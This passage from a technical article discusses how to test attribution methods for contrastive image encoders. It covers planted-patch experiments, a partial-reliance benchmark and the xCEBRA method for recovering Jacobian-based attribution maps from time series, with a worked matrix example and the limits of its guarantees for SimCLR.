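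The experiment did not include attribution maps, but it would be a good test for them. A faithful self-similarity map should put nearly all its weight on the patch, and BiLRP should match the patches in two views of the same image. Overlap with the patch would be a fair measure here because the correct region is known from the training. A method that still highlighted the dog or the horse would be wrong. However, the encoder had only three convolutional layers, so success on it would not guarantee success on a ResNet-50.

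An encoder that uses only the patch is also an easy case. In practice, users need to detect partial reliance. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a test for classifiers trained with labels, in which the planted feature becomes more useful in four steps. As a classifier comes to depend on this feature, its accuracy on clean images falls, and an explanation should give less importance to the real content of the images. On photographs of faces, one method that explains classifiers through named concepts gave the real concepts more importance instead. Their importance had a correlation of −0.84 with accuracy on clean images, because the method produced very large values when the classifier had stopped using those concepts. A similar test for SimCLR could add patches to a growing share of the training images.

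### Recovering a known map from a time series

Researchers can also generate the data themselves, so that they know which inputs depend on which hidden factors. In *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025) test a method called xCEBRA this way and prove that it recovers these dependencies under certain conditions. They designed it for recordings of brain activity, where the inputs are neurons and the factors might be an animal's position and speed.

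Let z be the hidden factors and g the process that turns them into measurements, x = g(z). The true map is based on the Jacobian J_g, the table of derivatives of every measurement with respect to every factor. An entry that is always zero means that the factor has no effect on that measurement. Contrastive training gives an encoder f that recovers the factors up to a linear mixture L, so f(g(z)) = Lz. Differentiating both sides gives

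$$J_f\,J_g=L$$

There are usually more measurements than factors, so many encoders satisfy this equation. xCEBRA penalises the size of J_f to select an encoder for which the pseudo-inverse of J_f is J_g L⁻¹. A pseudo-inverse is a generalised inverse for tables that aren't square. L mixes factors only within groups chosen in advance, so the pseudo-inverse shows which measurements each group affects.

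A small example shows why the inverse matters. Let x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂. An encoder can recover the second factor by computing x₂ − x₁, so

$$J_f=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_f^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row of J_f, which is the ordinary gradient for z₂, gives weight to both measurements. The second column of the inverse gives weight only to x₂, which is correct because z₂ has no effect on x₁.

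On artificial data with four to nine hidden dimensions, Schneider and colleagues measured how often a true connection got a higher score than a false one, where guessing gives 50%. xCEBRA scored 98.2%. With the same training, the ordinary gradient scored 88.0% and Integrated Gradients 86.9%. The best result with supervised training was 93.0%, from a network that also had the penalty.

These scores don't measure faithfulness to an encoder. In the example, the encoder uses x₁ to compute z₂ because it has to subtract the contribution of z₁. The ordinary gradient correctly shows this dependence but would score lower in this test because of it. As Schneider and colleagues say, their map describes the process that generated the data, not a particular model.

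The guarantee also depends on conditions that SimCLR doesn't meet. The factors must change over time in a specified way, independently of each other given their previous values, and the training must reach the minimum of the loss with unlimited data. *Identifiable attribution maps using regularized contrastive learning*, a 2023 workshop paper by the same researchers, also requires measurements of every group of factors except one. xCEBRA uses these measurements and the order of the recording to choose its positive pairs, whereas SimCLR uses altered copies of one photograph. Because the penalty is part of the training, the guarantee doesn't apply to an existing SimCLR encoder.

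Photographs cause further difficulties. The proof requires the measurements to determine all the factors, but a photograph contains no information about a heron completely hidden behind reeds. SimCLR's training also discards some factors by design, such as small changes of colour. And while a recording follows the same neuron throughout, the middle pixel may show a beak in one photograph and water in the next, so there is no fixed set of connections between pixels and factors to recover.
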